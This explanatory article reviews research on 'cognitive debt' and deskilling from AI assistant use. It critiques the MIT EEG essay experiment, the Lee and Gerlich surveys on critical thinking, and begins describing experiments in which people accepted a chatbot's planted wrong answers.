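# Cognitive debt and deskilling from reliance on AI assistants

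## What cognitive debt and deskilling mean

"Cognitive debt" and "deskilling" are names for harm that AI assistants may do to people who rely on them. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and code on request. Heavy users may think less, remember less, and lose skills or never gain them.

In this debate, "deskilling", the older term, means that a person can do less without help than they once could. "Cognitive debt" is recent in this sense. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used it to describe how people save mental effort now by relying on a tool but think less well later as a result. Journalists and researchers often use the two terms interchangeably and cite evidence for one as evidence for the other.

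### Cognitive offloading

Concerns about cognitive debt and deskilling both start from an ordinary habit that psychologists call cognitive offloading. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert defined it as physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding by changing the processing it requires. Examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Asking an LLM to outline an essay also fits the definition, but the user then hands over some of the reasoning as well as the remembering.

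People can hold only a little in mind at once, so offloading information to paper or a screen helps by freeing their attention for something else. It can also do harm, because the effort they skip may have helped them remember the material or kept a skill in practice.

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) found both effects in one task. Students copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures at each look, or offload by looking back repeatedly. Half the students had to wait two seconds each time they reopened the original. These students looked back less often and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test afterwards.

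Two follow-up experiments, each with 172 students like the original, had more mixed results. When students could choose how much to offload, warning them about the memory test did not eliminate the harm to their memory. But students whom the experimenters forced to offload as much as possible, and who knew that a test was coming, made up almost all of the loss. So the harm from offloading depends a good deal on whether the person is trying to learn. It is doubtful that people strike a sensible balance by themselves. *Get the unbalance right*, a paper on how offloading habits carry over between tasks, reports earlier findings that people offload more than they need to, and even more if someone has previously let them.

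The worry that relying on tools weakens the mind predates AI. *Engaging with Film to Teach Students About Virtuous Outsourcing of Cognitive Tasks* traces it to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memory. The best-known modern version is the "Google effect". Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in *Science* in 2011 that people who typed trivia statements into a computer recalled fewer if they expected the computer to save the statements than if they expected it to erase them. They also reported that hard trivia questions made people think of computers. After such questions, participants were slower to name the text colour of computer-related words, which suggests that the words had distracted them.

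The colour-naming result failed to replicate in 2018, when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The memory result has held up better. Schooler and Storm found it again in 2021, provided participants had reason to trust that the computer would save the information. Grinschgl and colleagues also describe a study in which people remembered word lists less accurately when they expected to have the lists at hand. The remaining finding is that people retain less of the particular information they expect to be able to look up. It does not show that memory in general gets worse.

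Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* explains how automation can erode the skill it still depends on. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill, often more than routine work does, because something has already gone wrong, but an operator who only watches gets no practice. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they once ran it by hand, which later operators will never have done. The argument therefore covers both experienced operators who lose their skills and new ones who never acquire them. It applies to LLMs to the extent that users switch from producing work to checking it.

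### Where the phrase "cognitive debt" comes from

The debt metaphor comes from software. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on building a finance program, compared shipping first-draft code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up the work if the team promptly repays it by rewriting the code. The danger is in leaving the debt unpaid. The code may work and satisfy the customer, but programmers who never rewrite it keep losing time to its flaws, and that lost time is the interest. Programmers came to call this "technical debt".

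Kosmyna and colleagues applied the idea of debt in code to the mind. Gorichanaz's newsletter essay *Cognitive Debt* quotes their account, in which putting off mental effort now leads to less critical inquiry, less creativity and more vulnerability to manipulation in the long run. Gorichanaz credits them with coining the term, but dementia researchers had already been using it for about a decade for something unrelated. *Sex differences in the association between repetitive negative thinking and neurofilament light* describes the researchers' "Cognitive Debt hypothesis" as the idea that persistent worry and brooding may help explain why people with depression or anxiety have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease.

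Within months, a competing meaning of cognitive debt became established in software engineering. The blog post *Cognitive Debt* (Storey, 2026) described a team of students building a product quickly for an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, they could not make a simple change without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, questioned them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

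*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software, and explicitly distinguishes this from Kosmyna and colleagues' use of the term for individuals. Evidence of one is therefore not necessarily evidence of the other. Storey's students lacked knowledge of one particular system, but they might all have been programming better than they did at the start of term. A team can also lack such knowledge without using AI, for instance after its most experienced member leaves.

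Some later papers separate these meanings less clearly. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) defines cognitive debt as a lack of understanding of a software system and cites the MIT essay experiment in support, although nobody in that experiment wrote software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources and calls the concept loosely defined. Its working definition is the gap between how well a person or team understands the software and how well their work requires them to understand it.

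### What the metaphor implies

Calling a loss of thinking a "debt" is a fairly strong claim, because it implies that the harm comes later than the benefit, grows with continued use of the tool, and persists after the person stops using it.

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, an economics working paper, wrote these commitments down as a formal model. Slightly simplified, its two central equations are:

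*k*′ = (1 − δ)*k* + ℓ(1 − *a*) + ν*x*

*b*′ = (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − ρ*x*

Here *k* is a person's unaided ability in one period and *k*′ is the same ability in the next. The person hands a fraction *a* of the hard thinking to AI and does an amount *x* of deliberate practice. Ability fades at rate δ, and it grows by ℓ(1 − *a*) from the thinking the person still does and by ν*x* from practice. The debt *b* is the stock of work the person produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. New reliance adds *d*(*a*) to the debt, practice reduces it by ρ*x*, and whatever remains grows at rate *r*.

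If someone hands over everything and never practises, *a* is 1, *x* is 0, and ability shrinks by the fraction δ each period. Someone who hands over only half the work may still improve, but more slowly than without the AI. In the debt equation, a person who gives up AI completely takes on no new debt, but the old debt keeps growing at the rate *r* until practice reduces it. Meng's reason is that gaps in the basics make later learning harder. This is plausible for a student who skipped algebra, but much less obvious for an office worker who has an assistant draft routine emails. Meng also assumes that *r* is positive and does not measure it.

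Cognitive debt can also grow through habit. Choudhuri and colleagues, in *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), proposed a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students delegate work, get worse at doing it alone, and so delegate more. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* describes a similar cycle and stresses that nobody has yet established it by following people over time. Even in software, Fowler warns in *Technical Debt*, the loan comparison often misleads people because technical debt does not really behave like a financial loan.

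### Four claims and the comparisons they need

The terms "cognitive debt" and "deskilling" cover at least four separate claims, which are easier to tell apart by what a study would have to compare to test each one.

The weakest claim is that people put in **less effort during use**. Researchers test this by giving people the same task with and without AI and measuring their effort as they work, for example by timing them, asking them how hard they are working, or recording electrical activity at the scalp, as Kosmyna and colleagues did. One would expect any labour-saving tool to reduce effort, and the reduction is not in itself a harm. Storey distinguishes offloading, the strategic delegation of a discrete task such as spell-checking, from what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. Both save effort, so researchers can't tell them apart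 by measuring effort alone.

**Poorer memory of the work produced** has to be measured after the task, by testing people on the product itself. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) did this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an LLM chat. The experimenters then planted errors in both pieces and asked the participant to find them. On average, participants finished the search 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who had relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. This is good evidence that people know their own code better than code they prompted for, but it isn't evidence that anyone became a worse programmer, since a developer can forget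 last week's code and write equally good code this week.

**Forgone learning** is skill or knowledge that a person would have gained by practising but did not because the AI did the work. To measure this, researchers need two groups that start at the same level, preferably through random assignment. One group practises with AI and the other without, and then both take the same test without AI. How well people do on such a test is their unaided performance. Scores from the practice sessions do not measure this, because they partly reflect the AI's work. The group that used AI may still have improved, but less than it would have without AI.

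To measure **deskilling**, researchers have to test how well people perform unaided before they start using AI, then test the same people unaided again later. Comparing AI users with non-users at a single moment isn't enough, because people with weaker skills may be more likely to use AI in the first place. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because skills fade and working conditions change for reasons unrelated to AI. The best design therefore also follows similar people who never used it. A study of colonoscopy in Poland used the before-and-after part of this design, comparing doctors' unaided detection rates before and after their clinics introduced AI.

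An invented example shows how easily the last two claims get mixed up. Two people each score 60 out of 100 on a test of some skill. One then spends several months working with an AI assistant, and scores 80 whenever it is available. The other practises without AI. At the end both take the test unaided:

| | Unaided, at the start | With AI | Unaided, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI user | 60 | 80 | 59 |
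| Person who practised without AI | 60 | – | 66 |

The AI user finishes 7 points behind. Six of those points are forgone learning, meaning improvement that the second person made and the AI user did not. The AI user is only 1 point below where they started, and 1 point on one test could easily be chance. An accurate headline that the AI user did worse could therefore mislead many readers into thinking that the AI had damaged the person's ability.

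A researcher who tested the pair only at the end would see scores of 59 and 66 and could not tell forgone learning from deskilling. Deskilling would produce the same gap if the AI user had started at 66 and lost 7 points while the other person stayed at 66. The two problems also call for different remedies, because someone who has missed out on learning needs the practice they skipped, whereas a skilled professional who is getting rusty may need only regular sessions without the AI. Beginners have little skill to lose and much to learn, so experiments on them mostly test for forgone learning. A test of deskilling has to start with people who are already good at the task.

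## The MIT essay-writing experiment and its critics

The experiment that made the term "cognitive debt" famous took place at the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna and colleagues described it in a preprint, a paper released before peer review, on 10 June 2025.

The MIT researchers recruited 60 adults aged 18 to 39, mostly students, from five universities around Boston, and reported on 54 of them. They randomly assigned 18 people to each of three groups. One group could use only ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Another could use any website but no LLM, with searches set to leave out AI-written answers. The third had no tools. Each participant wrote one 20-minute essay at each of three visits, answering questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, such as "Is having too many choices a problem?" Participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes while they wrote, and an experimenter interviewed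 them afterwards.

Because of scheduling, the sessions took place over four months. Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the no-tool group. Without warning, the experimenters had the ChatGPT group write unaided and the no-tool group use ChatGPT. Each person chose a topic they had written about in an earlier session.

### What the EEG measure captures

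Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes at the scalp, and each electrode picks up the combined signal of many thousands of neurons. In *You deserve better brain research*, a podcast episode about the preprint, the neuroscientist Juavinett and the psychologist Hicks compared this to hearing a stadium crowd roar. You can tell that something has happened on the pitch, but not what any one person is saying.

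Kosmyna and colleagues did not analyse how strong the signals were. They estimated connectivity, which is how well the recent signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. For each pair of electrodes they fitted a model of this form:

*X*(*t*) = *A*₁*X*(*t* − 1) + … + *A*ₚ*X*(*t* − *p*) + *E*(*t*)

Here *X*(*t*) holds the two signals at time *t*, the matrices *A* weight their values over the previous *p* time steps (usually about five), and *E*(*t*) is the prediction error. If past values from electrode 1 help predict the signal at electrode 2, this counts as an influence of 1 on 2, which can differ from the influence of 2 on 1. To calculate the "dynamic directed transfer function", the researchers split each influence by frequency and multiplied it by a measure of how closely the two signals move together at that frequency. They did this for all 1,024 pairings of 32 electrodes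 in four frequency bands: delta (up to 4 cycles per second), theta (4–8), alpha (8–12) and beta (12–30).

A high value therefore means that one signal statistically predicts another, not that nerve fibres join the two places. A low value does not mean that any connection has deteriorated. Juavinett and Hicks also objected to analysing the electrodes two at a time, because the method's inventors designed it to model all of them together. In a two-electrode model, a third source that drives both signals can look like a direct influence of one on the other.

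Higher connectivity isn't necessarily better, either. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, a news report reprinted from *Nature*, Kosmyna said that it might reflect deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or an overloaded mind. In the preprint, Kosmyna and colleagues interpret the no-tool group's high connectivity as deeper engagement, but they suggest that the ChatGPT group's connectivity fell from session to session because practice had made those people's brains more efficient.

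### Effort and essay quality in the first three sessions

The no-tool group had the highest connectivity overall. Kosmyna and colleagues report that total connectivity was 34–48% lower in the search group, depending on the frequency band, and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group in low-frequency networks. They write that connectivity falls steadily as people get more outside help.

Their direct comparison of the ChatGPT and search groups fits that summary less well. The alpha band totals were almost identical, at 0.891 for ChatGPT and 0.901 for search. The theta band total was higher for ChatGPT, at 0.920 against 0.826. The EEG data are better evidence of a difference between writing with and without a tool than of an effect specific to ChatGPT.

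Still, the ChatGPT users quite likely did less mental work. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that by the third session these users were mostly copying and pasting, with little editing. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), a separate experiment with 40 people, measured engagement by self-rating instead of EEG. Participants who used ChatGPT rated their cognitive engagement at 2.95 out of 5 on average, and those who did not use it rated theirs at 4.19. This evidence concerns only effort during use, which is the weakest of the four claims. Juavinett and Hicks added that people paid to have ChatGPT write an essay may simply have been bored. Kosmyna and colleagues did not publish the exact instructions, so it is unclear whether participants thought they were supposed to paste.

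Two English teachers who knew nothing about the groups marked the essays, and so did an AI judge. Some essays had near-perfect language and structure but little personal insight. The teachers called these "soulless" and marked them down for content and uniqueness. Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT group scored worse than the no-tool group, but their results by topic are mixed. On the question about having too many choices, both the teachers and the AI judge scored the no-tool essays low for content and the ChatGPT essays high. On a question about charity, most ChatGPT essays scored below average for structure. Marks for essays written with ChatGPT also do not measure how well participants perform without it.

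### Quoting and ownership

The most quoted behavioural result comes from the interviews. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, against 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. None of the ChatGPT users managed a correct quotation. The interviewers asked again after later sessions, and also asked participants how much of the essay they felt was theirs:

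| Out of 18 people per group | ChatGPT | Web search | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct quotation, session 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| No correct quotation, session 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| No correct quotation, session 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The gap in the first session is far too large to be chance. But most of it disappeared once people expected the question, and a difference of 6 against 2 in groups of 18 could easily be chance. The ChatGPT users could remember their essays reasonably well when they had a reason to, like some of the students Grinschgl and colleagues warned about a memory test.

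Psychologists have also known for decades that people remember material better if they produce it themselves, a finding called the generation effect. Juavinett and Hicks criticised Kosmyna and colleagues for not citing that research, since the first-session result is roughly what it predicts for anyone who reads a text instead of writing it.

In *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), researchers in Vienna and Dresden, questioned whether reciting a sentence is a good test of learning. ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to memorise, and one participant complained that long sentences were hard to remember. Understanding the argument seems more important than repeating its wording. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have tested understanding, but Kosmyna and colleagues did not report the answers.

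The ownership results are more mixed than the preprint's summary, which ranks the ChatGPT group lowest. In session 1, more ChatGPT users than search users claimed full ownership, although three ChatGPT users claimed none and nobody in the other groups did. Stanković and colleagues pointed out that reports of low ownership may simply be accurate. Someone who pasted in half an essay should claim only the other half, and doing so does not show that they have lost their sense of agency.

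### Does the fourth session show a debt?

Cognitive debt has to persist after people stop using the tool, so the claim depends almost entirely on session 4, the only session in which anyone from the ChatGPT group wrote without ChatGPT.

The nine former ChatGPT users showed higher connectivity than the no-tool group had in its first session, but lower than that group's later peaks. Their alpha-band connectivity was usually lower than the no-tool group's in its second and third sessions, while their beta-band connectivity was lower than in that group's third session but usually higher than in its second. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that relying on ChatGPT had left them with weaker engagement of the networks used for planning and generating text.

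Lack of practice could explain the same pattern. The former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the experiment, while the no-tool group had its highest readings on its second or third. People who had written nothing in the intervening weeks, with or without AI, might have produced similar readings. The former ChatGPT users' advantage over the no-tool group's first session is also weak evidence, because by then they knew the headset, the time limit and the topic. Adam Green, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American, noted that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one.

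To separate these explanations, the experimenters needed some participants to repeat their original condition in session 4, again on a familiar topic, but none did. The no-tool group switched to ChatGPT, so the two groups never wrote unaided in the same session. The experiment therefore can't measure forgone learning. It also can't measure deskilling, because participants took no writing test before the first session.

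The participants who switched to ChatGPT make the EEG results harder to interpret. Their theta connectivity totalled 1.087, compared with 0.394 for the original ChatGPT group in its first session and 0.132 in its third. Green called this the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that these participants had to reconcile ChatGPT's suggestions with ideas they had already worked out, or that the tool took more effort because it was new to them. With nine volunteers, either explanation is possible. But if ChatGPT use can coincide with unusually high connectivity, low connectivity isn't a reliable sign of ChatGPT's effect on people.

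**The quotation results contradict each other.** In their results section, Kosmyna and colleagues report that 7 of the 9 people writing unaided in session 4 quoted their essay correctly, compared with 1 of the 9 using ChatGPT. In the discussion, they reverse the figures and say that the unaided writers, who had previously used ChatGPT, mostly failed. Stanković and colleagues also noticed the discrepancy.

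If the results section is right, three sessions with ChatGPT did no visible harm to people's memory for their own writing. They could quote an essay once they had written it themselves, while people who had written unaided for months could no longer quote their essays as soon as they used ChatGPT. That would be evidence against a lasting debt. If the discussion section is right, former ChatGPT users could not recall a sentence from an essay they had written without help minutes earlier. That would be striking evidence that the effect carried over, though from only nine people.

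The version in the results section seems more plausible because it matches session 1, but the group labels are muddled there too. The summary at the end of that section attributes perfect recognition of old topics to the group that quoted well, but that result came from the people who had *started* without tools. Only the original interview data could show which version is correct.

Recognition of old topics is better evidence of a lasting effect. All nine people from the no-tool group recognised all three of the questions they had written about, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. This suggests that people forget essays they did not really write, but it does not show that the ChatGPT users had become worse at writing. The teachers and the AI judge gave high scores to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, although those writers had the advantage of a second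 attempt at the topic.

Kosmyna and colleagues introduce the term "cognitive debt" in their discussion and tie it to a finding about vocabulary. They argue that former ChatGPT users kept returning to a narrow set of ideas and reused phrases from the ChatGPT group's earlier essays, such as "before speaking", "perfect society" and "to show". But the essay questions contain "before we speak", "perfect society" and "to show vulnerability", so participants had an obvious source for these phrases other than ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues call the finding preliminary and say it needs a larger sample.

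### Statistical objections

Stanković and colleagues praised the researchers for collecting a valuable dataset but argued that it was too small for the number of comparisons. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the more usual 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100 people, still nearly twice the 54 in the study. The small sample is a serious problem for session 4 and for the comparisons by essay topic, some of which used only two to four essays per group, but it matters less for a huge difference such as the first quotation result.

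Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages, across the electrode pairs in the EEG analysis. If no real differences existed, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 50 "significant" results on average, so researchers apply a correction. Kosmyna and colleagues say they did this when multiple comparisons were involved, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which tests the correction covered or what error rate it allowed. Some of the EEG differences may well remain significant after a proper correction, but readers can't tell which from the preprint.

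Another objection concerns the counts of "significant connections". In the alpha band, Kosmyna and colleagues report 79 for the no-tool group and 42 for the ChatGPT group. Stanković and colleagues explain that each one is a link that was significantly *stronger in one group than in the other*. So 42 alpha links were stronger in people using ChatGPT, and the counts do not measure how many links were active or how much activity either group had. The totals can be close even when people describe the groups as very different. In the low-beta band they were 2.854 without tools and 2.653 with ChatGPT, a gap of about 7%. Counted this way, Stanković and colleagues add, the beta band as a whole favours the ChatGPT group.

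They also used the search group to argue against the debt theory. If handing work to a tool builds up a debt, people who relied on Google should have shown some of it. Yet in session 1 they could quote their essays exactly as well as people with no tool. One could reasonably reply that searchers handed over much less work because they still had to compose their own sentences, but that makes the result a finding about who wrote the text rather than about outside help in general.

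Some of the errors are simpler. Kosmyna and colleagues write that the no-tool group was more satisfied with its essays, but in session 1 it was the least satisfied. Only 15 of its 18 members were satisfied, compared with 17 ChatGPT users and all 18 search-engine users. They also describe their signal filters the wrong way round. Juavinett points out that the settings as written would have removed every brain frequency of interest. This is probably a typing mistake, but a peer reviewer would normally catch it.

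### How the authors and the press describe the study

Kosmyna and colleagues list several limits themselves. Their participants came from a few neighbouring universities and used one chatbot for one kind of task. The researchers did not separate stages of writing such as coming up with ideas and drafting. EEG cannot precisely locate activity deep in the brain, such as in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They call for longer studies of memory, creativity and fluency.

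Kosmyna and colleagues have softened their wording on the project's website. The preprint refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", while the website describes a "preliminary study" and the need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills". The website's wording is closer to what they measured.

The press was often less careful. The headline of AIwire's *AI Is Making Us Dumber, MIT Researchers Find* (2025) states a conclusion that the researchers reject. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "no" to the question of whether LLMs make us "dumber". They ask people not to use words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", or to write that LLMs make you stop thinking. They also complain that many journalists summarised the paper with LLMs. Even Time, which the project's website lists among outlets that avoided sensationalism, reported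 that LLM use "could actually harm learning". The researchers' own wording invites some of this coverage, though, since the preprint has a section headed "Cognitive 'Deficiency'".

Aigazine, an online AI magazine, reported the popular statistic that ChatGPT users had "47% reduced brain connectivity". The figure probably comes from the alpha-band counts, because 42 is 47% smaller than 79, but those counts do not measure total connectivity.

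Some research papers also misreport the experiment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) wrongly says that it involved a programming exercise and the older GPT-3.5 model. *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper about a writing tool, reports that the effect persisted when participants used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", but the experiment had no such condition.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no peer-reviewed version or direct replication of Kosmyna and colleagues' study, and no published reply to Stanković and colleagues. Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote in their FAQ that peer review had begun and could take up to two years. In August 2026 the Media Lab's publication page still listed the paper as a preprint, and *PAUSE* (2026), a September paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, cites it as one. A Chinese preprint index dates the paper to 31 December 2025, so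 Kosmyna and colleagues may have revised it, but the abstract there is unchanged. They had already collected data for another study, on "vibe coding", or building software by telling an AI what you want.

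## Surveys linking AI use to less critical thinking

Two 2025 surveys of how people use AI at work and in everyday life, both much larger than the MIT experiment, linked reliance on AI to less critical thinking. But both surveys used people's descriptions of themselves rather than tests of how well they analyse, check or judge information.

### Confidence in AI at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and other researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited the participants online. Almost all used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35. Each person described about three tasks they had done with AI, which gave 936 usable examples.

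Participants answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically in each example, and said yes for 555 of them (59%). They also rated how much more or less effort six mental activities took with AI than without it. The activities came from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals: recalling facts, understanding ideas, applying knowledge to a problem, breaking a problem down, putting ideas together, and evaluating the result. The share of ratings that were "less effort" or "much less effort" ranged from 55% for evaluating to 79% for understanding.

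The 59% figure is hard to interpret because the survey had no question about how often people think critically about similar tasks without AI. Some work doesn't call for much thought. In 55 of the 319 responses, people explained that a task, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting, was too trivial to need critical thinking.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. Lee and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of a "yes" when the other factors stay the same. A coefficient of β multiplies the odds by *e*^β.

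For confidence in the AI, β was −0.69. Since *e*^−0.69 is about 0.5, each extra point of confidence halves the odds. Someone with a 60% chance of saying yes has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Halving that gives 0.75, and 0.75 ÷ 1.75 is about 43%. The same calculation works for the other factors:

| One step up in | Coefficient | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI for this task | −0.69 | 43% |
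| Confidence in doing the task oneself | 0.26 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | 0.31 | 67% |
| General tendency to reflect on one's work | 0.52 | 72% |
| General trust in AI | −0.01 | 60% |

In the last two rows, a step is one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) rather than one point on the scale. All the results except the one for general trust remained significant after the researchers corrected for 98 comparisons.

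General trust in AI had no detectable link to whether people said they had thought critically, although people who trusted AI more reported less effort on four of the six activities. People with more confidence in the AI for the particular task reported less effort on five of the six. Those differences were small. Each extra point of confidence went with an effort rating at most 0.23 points lower, on a scale where "less effort" and "about the same" are one point apart.

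One explanation is that confidence in AI makes people careless, and some participants described something like this. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do so, and "just never thought about it". But easy tasks could produce the same pattern, because people would expect the AI to do them well and would see little to think about. Lee and colleagues did not measure task difficulty. Work pressure matters too. A sales representative with a daily quota said there was no time to ponder the AI's output.

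"Less effort" is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues offer four readings. People may do as much critical thinking as before but find it easier with the AI's support. They may hand the critical thinking over to the AI, or do less of it. Or they may confuse less work in general with less critical thinking. The researchers saw some participants make this mistake, often when they were happy with the AI's output.

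Participants' written answers suggest that they spent less effort finding information and solving problems, and more checking what the AI gave them and fitting it to their own situation. A nurse checked a leaflet that ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetics against the hospital's guidelines. A lawyer complained that the AI made things up and that checking it took valuable time. Such checking is critical thinking, but it gives people less practice at writing leaflets or finding the relevant law. The survey can't show whether this affects their skills, a question Bainbridge raised about plant operators.

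Headlines have presented the words "atrophied and unprepared" as the survey's finding about AI users. The phrase comes from the introduction, where Lee and colleagues paraphrase Bainbridge's argument about automation. They write that their analysis "does not establish causation".

### Gerlich's survey of AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, makes the stronger claim that frequent AI users have weaker critical thinking skills. Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. The sample is very unusual because nearly half of the people in it (323) had doctorates.

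People who used AI more reported more cognitive offloading and scored lower for critical thinking. The youngest group, aged 17 to 25, used AI more and had lower critical thinking scores, while people aged 46 and over showed the opposite pattern. It is unclear how strong the links are, because the paper gives two different sets of correlations for the same three pairs of measures:

| Pair | Correlation matrix | Summary table |
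|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for, which is 24% for −0.49 and 46% for −0.68. Gerlich also ran a regression that predicts critical thinking from AI use, education and several other answers, and it accounts for only 24.4% of the variation. Adding predictors can't make a regression account for less than AI use does alone, so the right figure is probably −0.49, which would still be a fairly strong correlation.

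Gerlich concludes that AI use reduces critical thinking partly by encouraging offloading. In the mediation analysis behind this claim, the total effect of −0.42 splits into −0.25 through offloading and −0.17 directly, so offloading accounts for about 60% of it. However, the calculation assumes, without testing, that AI use comes first, then offloading, then weaker thinking.

The questions about offloading cover searching with Google, setting reminders on a phone, depending on digital devices, and whether technology has made information easier to find, but none mentions AI. The main question about AI use gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, not chatbots. The measures of AI use and offloading have a correlation of 0.89, so both may largely capture a general reliance on digital technology.

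**The critical thinking score is the weakest part of the study.** All eight critical thinking questions in the published questionnaire ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. None has a right answer, so someone who is confidently wrong about fake news gets a high score. Gerlich nevertheless describes the score as covering "self-reported and assessed" skills and says that it draws on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people evaluate arguments and work through realistic problems. Four of the eight questions concern information or recommendations from AI tools, which people who hardly use AI may find difficult to answer.

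The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* mistakenly reported that frequent users had done worse on critical thinking tests. The paper's own wording is easy to misread that way.

The statistics also have problems. In September 2025 the journal published a correction (Gerlich, 2025, *Correction*) because a table about "deep thinking activities", such as reading books and solving puzzles, duplicated the table about critical thinking. The replacement has new figures for age and occupation, but its education figures are still the same as those in the critical thinking table, which would almost never happen with two different outcomes.

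Those figures are also implausible, because they imply that education accounts for 86% of the variation (about 1,054 of 1,219 units). Elsewhere, Gerlich reports a correlation of 0.34 between education and critical thinking, which corresponds to about 12%. For deep thinking activities, another test in the paper implies that education explains only about 2% of the variation in people's ranked answers. Gerlich also cites the critical thinking table as evidence that scores differ with AI use, but the table has no row for AI use. Gerlich states that the error did not affect the scientific conclusions, but readers would need the raw data to check that.

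### Why the surveys cannot show a decline

Even without these problems, neither survey could show that AI had weakened anyone's thinking, because the researchers questioned each person only once. People who already disliked checking sources may have turned to AI to avoid doing so. Age could also explain the link, since young adults may use more new technology and have less experience judging information. Gerlich says the regression controls for demographic differences, but the published list of predictors includes education and omits age.

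With the other answers held constant, the regression also oddly linked more reliance on AI for decisions to *higher* critical thinking scores, and more deep thinking to lower ones. Such reversals can happen when predictors overlap heavily, and they are a reason not to take any one coefficient too seriously.

Some of Gerlich's interviewees feared that they were losing their ability to think critically, but people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. Gerlich acknowledges that the study relies on self-reports and calls for experiments and studies that follow people over several years.

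*Thinking Less, Trusting More* has similarly limited evidence for its "cognitive debt cycle". In its survey of 299 science and engineering students, those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking. The study did not test the students to see whether those habits had changed.

### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", or uncritical acceptance of AI answers. They were run at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in total.

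Participants answered seven questions based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o if they wanted to. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was not. Because its wrong answers were assigned at random, the chatbot's answers must have caused the difference between 71.0% and 31.5%. People with access to it rated their confidence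 at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone.

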